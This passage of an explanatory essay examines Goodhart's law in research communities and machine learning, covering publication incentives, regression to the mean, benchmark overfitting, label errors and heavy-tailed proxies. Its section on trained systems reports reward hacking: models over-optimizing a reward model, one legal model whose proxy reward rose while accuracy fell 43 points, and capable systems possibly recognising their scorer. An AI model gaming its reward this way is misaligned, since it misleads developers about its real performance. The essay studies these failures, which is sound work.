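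In other runs, the replication rate could evolve. The 2016 paper reported that it rose to about 8%, but this result came from a coding error. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023), Kohrt's team wrote a new program from the published description, without looking at the original code. Replication rose to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 steps, then fell. At first, laboratories benefited from quick, careless replications, which they could publish whatever the result. As effort dropped, new hypotheses gave positive results more often. Leaving penalties aside, a new study earns more on average than a replication once more than half of new studies come out positive, because a positive new study earns one point and a replication earns half a point.

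Smaldino and McElreath (2023), in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*, confirmed the error. Effort still collapsed in the corrected version, so their main conclusion stands. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, also reproduced the decline before simulating random audits as a remedy. Kohrt and colleagues add that a later model, in which a laboratory's chance of being copied was proportional to its points, gave qualitatively similar results. The decline therefore doesn't depend on copying only the highest-scoring laboratories.

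### When pressure to publish improves the work

The decline does depend on what effort buys. In the 2016 model, a careful laboratory tests its hypotheses better but draws them from the same bag as everyone else. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, which came out in a journal in 2021, keep the pressure to publish but let a laboratory use effort to find better hypotheses, by developing theory and reading earlier work. The probability that the hypothesis it tests is true becomes

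P(true) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

This equals b₀ at the minimum effort of 1 and approaches b₁ as effort grows. In the main simulation, b₀ is 1% and b₁ is 25%. With this change, effort rose over time, and false positives stayed close to the lowest rate the field's methods allowed.

Stewart and Plotkin also changed the formulas for true and false positives, but those changes do not explain the result. Effort still collapsed when they gave every laboratory either the weak hypotheses or, without requiring any work, the strong ones. It stayed high only when laboratories had to work for the strong hypotheses.

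Suppose a laboratory in their model cuts its effort from 7 to 2. If 25% of its hypotheses are true regardless of effort, its output rises from 24 papers per 100 steps to 29. But if finding good hypotheses takes effort, the share that are true drops from 22% to 13%, and its output falls from 21 papers to 19. These figures assume that the false positive rate can't go below 4%, that laboratories never miss a true effect, and that effort slows work as much as in the 2016 model.

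A laboratory at the minimum effort of 1 would still publish the most, with 100 papers, because it would declare everything true. But laboratories change their methods gradually, and one that starts at an effort of 7 would have to publish less for a while before reaching 1. Stewart and Plotkin therefore find two stable states, one careful and one careless, and which one a community reaches depends partly on where it starts. In their model too, replication alone does not make a careless field careful. Imposing replication as a policy can help keep a field careful, but the practice tends to disappear if laboratories are free to choose.

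Neither paper fits its model to a real field. They differ on whether thinking harder about what to test raises a laboratory's output enough to justify the time, which is an empirical question whose answer could vary between fields. It probably does in a field with strong theory, and probably doesn't where one hypothesis looks about as plausible as the next. In the invented field, competition for a higher score will encourage people to understand how AI systems deceive if that is the quickest way to raise the score, or to try another 25 versions if that is quicker.

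### Funding and peer review in 2026

Several papers from 2026 claim that the pressure is growing. Most of what they offer is argument.

Müller (2026), in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, draws on almost four decades of applying for European research grants and judging other people's applications. He says panels increasingly reward proposals that are easy to evaluate, with detailed plans and predictable outcomes, and that three trends are making this worse: consultants write proposals for a fee, AI systems can now write competitive ones, and panels are short of qualified reviewers. Conflict-of-interest rules add to the shortage by excluding the people who know a specialised field best. Reviewers who know the field less well then have to rely more on how a proposal looks, which consultants and AI systems are good at improving.

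Müller gives an insider's account and has no dataset of his own. He mentions that some consultants advertise a 65% success rate in one European scheme, about three times the average. This figure comes from advertising, and the consultants may also pick the strongest clients.

Sobkowicz also makes an argument, but he supports it with other people's data. In a 2016 field experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, grant evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower ratings. Sobkowicz takes this as evidence that funding selects against novelty, but the evaluators might have been right about some of those proposals, and the ratings alone can't show whether they were. He also asked funding agencies how many of their projects had failed to deliver the promised breakthroughs. They answered either that none had or that they do not provide such information. This is only an anecdote, but if it is typical,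 funders are selecting projects year after year without finding out how well their selection works.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* formally models how researchers respond to such conditions. It defines verification pressure as the number of claims submitted times the effort needed to check each one, divided by the community's capacity for checking. Once this exceeds 1, reviewers can check only a fraction q of the claims and judge the rest by proxies. Researchers then divide their effort between making a paper true and making it look good. The benefit of making it look good is proportional to 1 − q, the share of claims that nobody checks.

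Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and can check 2,500, so q, the share checked, is 25%. If AI writing tools double the number of papers, q falls to 12.5% and the return on appearances rises by a sixth. When that return exceeds the return on even the first bit of honest work, researchers in the model stop doing honest work. The paper calls this collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if claims keep multiplying and checking capacity does not, but this depends on the model's assumptions, including that researchers care only about the conference's score. The paper has no measurements showing how close any real conference is to the threshold.

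### A trained system with a measurable aim

In most of these cases nobody can observe the aim, so nobody can tell when more pressure began to do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by using an artificial aim. AI companies often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Gao and colleagues treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth, the "gold" reward. They used that model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as the proxies.

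They then pushed a language model towards answers with high proxy scores, using two methods. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself. *Best-of-n* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, much as a conference that accepts one paper in n keeps the top-rated one. They also recorded the gold reward throughout.

They measured how far the optimized answers had moved from the original ones by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward was

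- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants estimated from the data. In both cases the gold reward rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps going up. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 that is d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

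They interpreted the curve using Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants. The regressional variant, noise in the proxy, would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy score, but would not make it fall under ordinary assumptions about the noise. They therefore expected the extremal variant to cause most of the fall, as answers moved outside the range the proxy was trained on. They thought the causal variant would look much like the regressional one in their data, and that their models were too weak to produce the adversarial one. These are interpretations of a single curve, and the experiment did not separate the variants. The gold reward also came from a model, so the setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

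In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a much larger gold model and varied the number of labelled comparisons, D, up to 300,000. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log D, KL). More optimization helps up to a point, beyond which the proxy contains too little information about the aim to be worth optimizing further. Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter.

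Fresh labels during training help too. Gao and colleagues (2022) derived, from simplifying assumptions they had not tested, that retraining the proxy k times adds an amount proportional to log k, so going from one round to two gains as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the conclusion that the gains diminish. The result may also apply to a research field that replaces its benchmark every few years.

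*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gathers mixed evidence on whether larger models over-optimize more. More capable systems often exploit a badly specified reward further, but in one comparison a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more drastic failure than Gao's, in a model trained for legal reasoning. The proxy reward rose during training, while accuracy on 320 separate test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and the reverse happened on only 4. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Müller makes a similar complaint about grant proposals, except that the developers of the legal model had an answer key to check against.

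Aouad and colleagues found that optimizing a reward behaves much like picking the best of many random candidates using noisy comparisons. A prize committee does roughly the same thing, so the basic process may be quite similar in a research community and a trained system. The two differ mostly in who can see what is happening and who can change it.

| | Research community | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
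| Explicit objective | Usually none. Many people apply criteria of their own that favour similar numbers | A score that the developers have chosen or trained |
| Number of selection steps | Few in hiring and training, where a round takes years. Many on a benchmark, where it takes hours | Often thousands in one run. The legal model's training involved about 15,000 reward calculations |
| Awareness of the proxy | Members can know that the score is a proxy, and can argue about it or exploit it | Gao and colleagues expected no deliberate manipulation from their 2022 models. More capable systems may recognise the scorer |
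| Freedom to change the aim | Members can come to want something else, without anyone deciding it | Developers set the objective, and the system can't replace it by agreement |
| Correction by outside results | Failed replications and disappointing applications, often years later | Developers can test against a better measure during training and stop, if they have one |

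## Selecting for noise: the regressional variant

When a community chooses by a noisy score, its choices will usually turn out worse than their scores suggested, even if everyone is honest and nobody reacts to the score. High scorers tend to be both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to the next test. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental of their four effects because, as long as the measure is inexact, "it cannot be avoided".

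### The shrinkage formula

The size of the disappointment depends on how much of the variation in scores is noise. Suppose that M = G + noise, where G and the noise are independent, both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the noise averages zero. Then:

1. The variance of the scores is Var(G) + Var(noise), because the variances of independent quantities add up.
2. The covariance of G and M is Var(G), because the two vary together only through the G that M contains.
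3. With normal distributions, the best prediction of G from M is a straight line, and its slope is the covariance divided by the variance of M.

If μ is the average over all items, an item that scores m has an expected aim of

E(G | M = m) = μ + (m − μ) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

The fraction at the end is the shrinkage factor. If it is 0.8, on average 80% of an item's lead over the others is real and 20% is luck. It equals the square of the correlation between M and G, so even a proxy with a correlation as high as 0.89 has a shrinkage factor of only about 0.8.

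The expected aim rises with the score, so the top scorer remains the best choice as long as all the scores are equally noisy and the distribution is normal. If very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, the highest scores can consist almost entirely of error.

### One hundred detection methods

In the invented field, whose members test deception detectors on 1,000 transcripts, let the noise be only the luck of which transcripts ended up in the test set. A method's true accuracy is then its accuracy on an endless supply of similar transcripts. (Its accuracy in deployment may be different again.)

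If a method's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 1,000 test items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If a field tests 100 such methods and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 83%, because the best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean. Its inventors can report a three-point improvement even though their method is no more accurate than the others. Testing 1,000 methods instead of 100 would raise the winning score by only about one more point, to 84%.

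In a real field, some methods would be better than others. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance of the aim, true accuracy, is then 4 and that of the noise is 1.6, which gives a shrinkage factor of 4 / 5.6, or about 0.71. The highest of 100 scores will be about 85.9%. Of its 5.9-point lead over the average, 4.2 points are real progress and 1.7 are luck. Selecting on true accuracy would yield a method with about 85.0% instead of 84.2%, so the noise lowers the true accuracy of the selected method by less than a point.

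The harm is greater when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one laboratory tests its detector on only 100 transcripts and reports 88%, while another tests its own on all 1,000 and reports 86%. The first score has a standard error of 4 points and a shrinkage factor of 0.2, so the first detector's expected accuracy is 81.6%, compared with 84.3% for the second. Anyone who ranks the two by raw score will probably choose the worse one, and such rankings generally favour whoever ran the smallest test.

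### Why similar methods reduce the effect

So far the errors have been independent, but methods in the same field often fail on the same items. If two detectors find the same transcripts hard, an unusually easy test set raises both scores and leaves the ranking as it was. Only the transcripts that one detector gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. If d is the proportion of such transcripts and n is the size of the test set, the standard error of the difference between two equally accurate methods is

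√(d / n)

Two methods with 80% accuracy and independent errors would differ on 32% of the transcripts, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points. If they differ on only 8%, it is 0.9 points. When all 100 methods are this similar, the luck that can separate them is half as large:

| Methods in the field | Expected top score | True accuracy of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equal methods, independent errors | 83.2% | 80% |
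| 1,000 equal methods, independent errors | 84.1% | 80% |
| 100 equal methods, similar errors | 81.6% | 80% |
| 100 methods of varying accuracy, independent errors | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| 100 methods of varying accuracy, similar errors | 85.3% | 84.8% |

The luck that all the methods share remains in their scores. They may all score too high or too low on a particular test set, but this doesn't affect which one is selected.

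Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this similarity for 66 systems that classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard computer vision benchmark. On average, two systems were either both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. By the formula above, that reduces the luck separating two systems by more than a third. Mania and colleagues also calculated that, ignoring similarity, researchers could test about 257,000 systems on ImageNet's 50,000 images before the risk that any score was more than a percentage point off rose above 5%. Accounting for similarity roughly quadrupled that number. These figures assume that researchers don't use earlier scores to design later systems, but in practice they do.

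### The significance filter

In many sciences the selection works through a threshold, because journals prefer *statistically significant* results. A result is significant if one at least as extreme would be unlikely, by convention less than 5% likely, if there were no real effect. A small study can reach significance only if its estimate is large, so the estimates that pass this "significance filter" are mostly too high.

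The psychologist from the previous section can run one study with 200 participants or five with 40 each. Suppose the treatment really raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and half the participants in each study receive it.

| | One study of 200 | Each study of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Smallest significant estimate | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Chance of significance | 56% | 16% |
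| Average significant estimate | 0.40 | 0.79 |

The five small studies produce 0.78 significant results on average, against 0.56 for the large one, but the small studies that reach significance give estimates more than two and a half times the true effect. The psychologist has not cheated. Each estimate was unbiased, and the bias came from selecting the significant ones.

### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

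If published effects are partly luck, they should shrink when other researchers repeat the study. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and published its findings in 2015. Sobkowicz reports that 36 of 97 results were significant again. The New York Times (2026) reports that 39% matched the original results, probably by a different criterion.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, covered more fields. They retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. If the original estimates had been correct, a typical replication would have had a 99.6% chance of reaching significance, but only 49% of the papers replicated by that standard. The median effect, measured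 as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. The replication found a smaller effect in 80% of the papers where the team could compare the two, whereas we would expect about half without selection.

Tyner and colleagues expected some of this decline because they had chosen only positive results to repeat. But that choice can't have mattered much, because when they collected every claim from 200 papers, 90% were significant. So if selection explains the decline, it mostly happened earlier, when researchers and journals decided what to publish.

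The filter probably doesn't explain the whole fall in effect sizes. The original studies had a median of 206 participants, which gives a correlation a standard error of roughly 0.07. The median effect fell by 0.15, about twice that. Many of the studies were smaller and therefore noisier, but selection for chance alone would have to be very severe to produce such a fall in a typical study. Researchers who try several analyses and report the best one add further selection for luck. Some replications may also have differed from the original in ways that mattered, or missed a real effect. The project did not separate these causes. The replication rate also depends heavily on the criterion used. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 criteria, which gave rates from 29% to 75%.

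### Using one test set again and again

AI researchers have a version of this problem that the shrinkage formula doesn't cover. They reuse the same test set for years and design new methods after seeing how earlier ones scored. As a result, methods come to fit the particular items in the test set, which is called *adaptive overfitting*.

In theory, adapting to the scores can be much worse than picking the best of many independent methods. Suppose an entrant in the invented field submits 100 detectors that flip a coin for each transcript. Their true accuracy is 50%, and the luckiest will score about 54%. But the entrant can then reverse all the verdicts of every detector that scored below 50% and let the 100 detectors vote. The vote will score about 60% on the test set and still 50% on new transcripts. In general, according to Mania and colleagues, with k methods and n test items the error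 grows roughly as √(log k / n) if researchers fix the methods in advance, but it can grow as √(k / n) if they adapt to the scores. Going from 100 methods to 10,000 multiplies the first error by 1.4 and the second by 10.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addressed this worry in machine learning competitions, where participants had complained that scores on public leaderboards were inflated. It proposed a leaderboard that tells entrants only whether they have beaten the previous best, so that they can't combine many small hints about the test set as in the coin-flip example.

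### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been competing on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and retested systems from the whole period. Accuracy was lower on the new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet.

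At first sight this looks like a decade of overfitting. Recht and colleagues pointed out that the drop has three possible parts: adaptation to the old test set, a systematic difference between the old and new images, and chance. Chance could account for only about a point on ImageNet. To separate the other two, they compared older systems with newer ones. If researchers had increasingly adapted to the old images, the newest systems should have lost the most. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies instead followed the line

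new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

so a system with 90% on the old test set would get about 79% on the new one, and a system with 95% about 88%. The five-point lead grew to more than eight. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11. The ranking also barely changed on either benchmark. The improvements were therefore real, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

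Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found out why the new ImageNet pictures were harder. Recht's team had tried to match them to the old ones by how many of about ten online workers recognised the object in each. Most of the candidate pictures were harder to recognise than the old ones, which ImageNet's creators had already filtered. A candidate recognised by eight out of ten workers was therefore more likely than an old picture with the same score to have got it by luck. When Engstrom's team asked 40 workers about each picture, recognition averaged 85% for the old pictures and 81% for the new ones, although Recht's team had measured slightly higher recognition for the new ones. After Engstrom's team corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5. Selecting for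 noise had caused much of the drop after all, but it happened when Recht's team chose pictures for the new test set, not when the field chose systems.

Recht and colleagues ruled out the kind of overfitting in which later systems improve only on the old test set. They acknowledged that adaptation might have lowered every system's accuracy on new images by about the same amount, an effect their comparison could not reveal. To test for that, researchers would need new images drawn from exactly the same source as the old ones.

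### Evidence from Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, has test sets of this kind. It usually splits a competition's test items at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public scores throughout the competition, but they see their private scores, which decide the final ranking, only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

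In most of the competitions, the private scores closely followed the public ones. Even among the top 10% of submissions in the largest competitions that used accuracy as the score, the gap was only about a percentage point. Gaps too large for chance were most common among these top submissions and least common among each team's first, as we would expect if entrants had adapted a little to the public part. Of the five competitions with larger average gaps, one had a division that was not properly random, and the other four had very small test sets. One of the small sets contained about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people, so they held much less independent information than 4,000 unrelated recordings would. Roelofs and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting, but the invented field has 1,000.

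A low average can hide exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle challenge with nearly 2,000 participants on detecting the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. The team that led the public ranking had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. The winner's lead held up when researchers repeatedly resampled the test data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variation.

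The original fear therefore looks exaggerated, at least for large test sets under Kaggle's rules, which hide the labels and limit how often people can submit. But in the invented field, anyone can download the labels, so a laboratory can run the coin-flip trick, or a subtler version of it, thousands of times in an afternoon.

The evidence is also thinner for language models than for image classifiers. Recht and colleagues suggested repeating their experiment on language tasks. *MS MARCO* (2021) provides a small test from web search, where systems rank documents by how well they answer a query. The top system on the public leaderboard, which used 5,793 queries, came third or fourth on average on 45 private ones, depending on the scoring rule. The drop may be overfitting, but with only 45 queries a leader would often slip a few places by chance. Web text used to train a language model may also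 include the test questions and answers. The model's score is then too high even before any selection, and the reassuring results from 2019 do not apply.

### Whether this is Goodhart's law at all

Goodhart was describing people who change their behaviour when a central bank tries to control them. Regression to the mean happens even if nobody responds, so the regressional variant departs from his original meaning.

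Selection for luck may have contributed to Goodhart's own example, because central banks tended to choose the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record. This is an inference, not part of his explanation. Suppose a bank has 15 years of annual figures for five aggregates, each with a true correlation of 0.80 with income. If their errors are independent, the highest correlation in the records will be about 0.89. After the bank chooses that aggregate, we should expect its correlation to fall back to 0.80, even if savers and lenders behave exactly as before. Real aggregates overlap (most include cash, for example), so their errors are similar and the fall would be smaller.

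Luck of this kind would make the chosen aggregate's reliability fall further than the others', because it started from a better record. But the chosen aggregate would end up about as reliable as those the bank had rejected, and its relationship with income would weaken rather than collapse. Goodhart's remark that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the chosen aggregates could mean that their reliability fell further or that they ended up less reliable than the rest, and only the latter would require something more than luck.

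## Scores outside the familiar range: the extremal variant

Noise makes the top-scoring methods look better than they are, but if it is equally strong at every level, a higher score usually still means a better method. In the extremal variant, the relation between the proxy and the aim itself changes at the highest scores.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. People may have assumed too simple a relation, such as a straight line when the true relation is a curve that looks straight over the range they have seen. Or the relation may change beyond some point. Their example is an instrument that measures wind speed correctly up to its design limit and reads too low above it. Taking more readings would reduce noise but wouldn't correct the error above that limit.

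### Wrong labels in the invented field

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 test transcripts (4%) in the invented field have the wrong label. A perfect deception detector scores 96%, because it disagrees with all 40 wrong labels. A method can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels.

Let a be the share of the correctly labelled transcripts that a method judges correctly, and r the share of the 40 wrongly labelled ones on which it agrees with the wrong label. If the aim is accuracy on these transcripts with every label corrected, then

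M = 0.96a + 0.04r

G = 0.96a + 0.04(1 − r)

An ordinary method's mistakes are independent of the labellers' mistakes, so the method is wrong equally often on both kinds of transcript, and r = 1 − a.

| Method | Score (M) | True accuracy (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, a = 80% | 77.6% | 80% |
| Good, a = 90% | 86.8% | 90% |
| Perfect | 96% | 100% |
| Perfect, except that it reproduces half the wrong labels | 98% | 98% |
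| Perfect, except that it reproduces all the wrong labels | 100% | 96% |

Up to 96%, each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.92 points to the score, so the field can safely choose by score. In the last two rows, true accuracy falls by one point for each point the score rises.

Whether methods score in that range depends on the kind of labelling error. If the labellers made random mistakes, a method can't learn them without seeing the test labels, and the best scores will bunch just below 96%, where the test can barely distinguish them. But if the labellers tended to mark jokes as deceptive, and also labelled the training transcripts, a method trained on those transcripts will learn to do the same and can then outscore a perfect detector. On this test set the damage is at most four points, but it would be larger in deployment if jokes made up a fifth of the conversations.

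### Label errors in ImageNet

Several groups have looked for this pattern in the image benchmark ImageNet. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels, and online workers checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across the ten sets, and about 6% were wrong in ImageNet.

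Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet pictures whose labels the workers had corrected. A large model, NASNet, ranked first on the original, wrong labels, and a small one, ResNet-18, ranked last. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 ranked first and NASNet fell to 29th. The large models had apparently learned more of the labellers' systematic mistakes. Some of this reversal may come from the algorithm used to find the errors, which relied on the predictions of ResNet-50, a model from the same family as ResNet-18.

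Correcting the label errors left the ranking on the full test set essentially unchanged, because the relabeled pictures made up only about 3% of the set. If they had made up 9%, ResNet-18 would have beaten ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. The ranking was therefore sound on this test set, but it might not be on noisier data.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares classifiers' accuracy on the original labels with their accuracy on a new set of labels. The two were closely related among the weaker half of the classifiers but less so among the stronger half, as the extremal variant predicts. Several classifiers agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that ordinary annotators could not, on average, tell the best models' predictions from ImageNet's own labels, so their judgments would no longer show whether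 a higher score was real progress.

The most recent relabelling, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), found many more errors. It reports that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that a third of the pictures fit more than one label. If so, a classifier that always named something in the picture could score at most about 88% on the original labels, and probably less, because when a picture showed several objects it would have to guess which one the labeller had chosen. But *Are we done with ImageNet?* had already reported a model that scored 89.0%. That model had probably learned some of the labellers' errors or habits.

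The new labels raised the accuracy of conventionally trained classifiers by at most 1.2%, but raised the accuracy of multimodal language models, which handle both text and images, by 5 to 6%. This is probably because the conventional classifiers had trained on ImageNet's labels and learned their quirks. Anyone comparing the two on the old labels would therefore have underrated the language models.

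### Correlation among the top scores

A wrong label can add only one item to a score, but a paper's citation count has no maximum, so its discrepancy could be enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, whose examples include research papers and citation counts, study what happens as selection becomes stricter. They keep only the top fraction α of items by score and calculate the correlation between proxy and aim among those:

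ρ_α = Cov_α(G, M) / √(Var_α(G) × Var_α(M))

The subscript restricts each quantity to the top fraction. The result depends on the *tails* of the distributions, meaning how often very large values occur.

With normal distributions, very large discrepancies almost never occur, and the correlation between score and aim weakens very slowly as selection tightens. If the discrepancy is independent of the aim and has half its standard deviation, the correlation is 0.89 over all items, 0.64 in the top 10% by score, 0.53 in the top 1% and 0.35 in the top millionth. The average value of the aim among the selected items keeps rising as selection tightens.

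A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces a huge value now and then. In a power law, the density at x is proportional to x^−β. With β = 4, for example, a discrepancy above 20 is an eighth as likely as one above 10. Suppose that the aim lies between 0 and 1 and that the discrepancy follows a power law. If the threshold m is high enough, the items that pass it and have an aim of g will have an average score of

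m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

With m = 10 and β = 4, this comes to 15 for worthless items (g = 0) and 14.5 for the best ones (g = 1), so the correlation among the winners is negative. A worthless paper needs more luck to pass the threshold, and under a power law, papers that need more luck overshoot it by more on average.

In this model, as selection gets stricter, the average aim of the selected items first rises, then falls back towards the average of all items, which is what the community would get by choosing at random. It can't fall below that average as long as the discrepancy is independent of the aim.

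Heavy tails can also help. If the aim has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, the correlation between score and aim approaches 1 among the top items. Citations could therefore be an excellent guide to the very best papers if a few papers are worth thousands of ordinary ones and luck is less extreme than that.

### A rule of thumb for how strictly to select

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a fraction of items smaller than ε = √(ρ⁻² − 1) can do harm, where ρ is the correlation between score and aim over all items. They derived this for an aim that has a maximum and small, independent discrepancies with a power-law tail. For normal distributions, they say the correlation among the selected items persists roughly as long as the fraction exceeds exp(−1/(2ε²)).

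| Overall correlation | Smallest safe fraction, power-law discrepancy | Rough limit, normal discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% (49% in their paper) | 12% |
| 0.97 | 25% | 0.03% |
| 0.99 | 14% | about 1 in 50 billion |
| 0.99995 | 1% | no practical limit |

A conference that accepts a quarter of its papers would need reviewers' scores to correlate with the papers' worth at 0.97 to satisfy the rule for power laws. But the rule can be far too strict. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the aim and the discrepancy both follow power laws, the rule's limit is to select no less than about one item in 256, but the harm began only at about one in four million.

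Averaging several proxies, as Campbell hoped to do with indicators, reduces the typical discrepancy, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that the average is still as heavy-tailed as its worst component.

### When the discrepancy depends on the aim

Independence is a doubtful assumption for research. For example, surprising claims may attract more citations and also be false more often, in which case the worst papers would tend to get the most undeserved citations. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and distinguish four outcomes as selection on the proxy becomes ever stricter.

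| Outcome | Correlation among the selected | Average aim of the selected |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Any | Approaches its minimum |

By these definitions, the wrong labels in the invented field have a weak effect, because a method with a perfect score still has a true accuracy of 96%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called their power-law case strong because the correlation turns negative. The later paper classifies it as weak because the average value of the aim only falls back to the average for all items.

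If the aim and the discrepancy are both normal and the aim varies more, the outcome is benign even when they depend on each other. Suppose the aim has a variance of 4 and the discrepancy a variance of 1. If they are independent, raising a high threshold by one point raises the average aim of the selected items by about 0.8 points, which is the shrinkage factor from the previous section. The average rises by about 0.71 points if their covariance is 1, and by about 1 point if it is −1.

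Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example has a much worse outcome. The aim averages 1 over all items and can't go below 0, and items with a low aim tend to have the largest discrepancies. As selection gets stricter, the average aim of the selected items falls towards 0, whereas random choice would give an average of 1. The fall is faster when the tail of the discrepancy is lighter, so a heavier tail does not always mean more harm. They constructed this example to show what is possible and don't claim that any real proxy behaves this way.

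### Do real proxies have heavy tails?

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested whether some of the reward models used to train language models produce heavy-tailed scores. They had one model score 16,000 pieces of generated text, plotted the sorted scores against what normal and exponential distributions would produce, and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how quickly a tail thins out. The scores looked roughly normal, though a test on random strings of text was less clear. Kwa and colleagues could observe only the proxy, but they argue that a light-tailed proxy makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely.

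The same argument would not settle the question for citations. A few papers receive thousands of citations and many receive hardly any, which is compatible with a heavy-tailed aim, a heavy-tailed discrepancy or both. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that feedback loops can produce power laws, and citations probably have such a loop, because researchers find papers in the reference lists of other papers. That makes a heavy-tailed discrepancy plausible but doesn't prove it.

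The answer also depends on the scale. Taking the logarithm of every citation count shortens the tail without changing which papers are in the top 1%. It is therefore better to test whether the top papers are as good as their rank suggests. Experts could rate papers without seeing the authors, the journal or the citation count. Researchers could then check whether the average rating, which is itself a proxy for quality, keeps rising from the top 10% to the top 1% and the top 0.1%. They would have to add extra highly cited papers, because a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten from the top 0.1%.

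A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so strictly speaking its discrepancy has no heavy tail. But a field could have a few methods whose scores are inflated by 40 points while the rest are off by two or three. Testing all the methods on new items would reveal these outliers. When Recht's team did this with image classifiers, the new scores plotted against the old ones lay close to a line, which suggests there were no such outliers.

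### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. An AI system reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after engineers filtered out tasks that looked unfair.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

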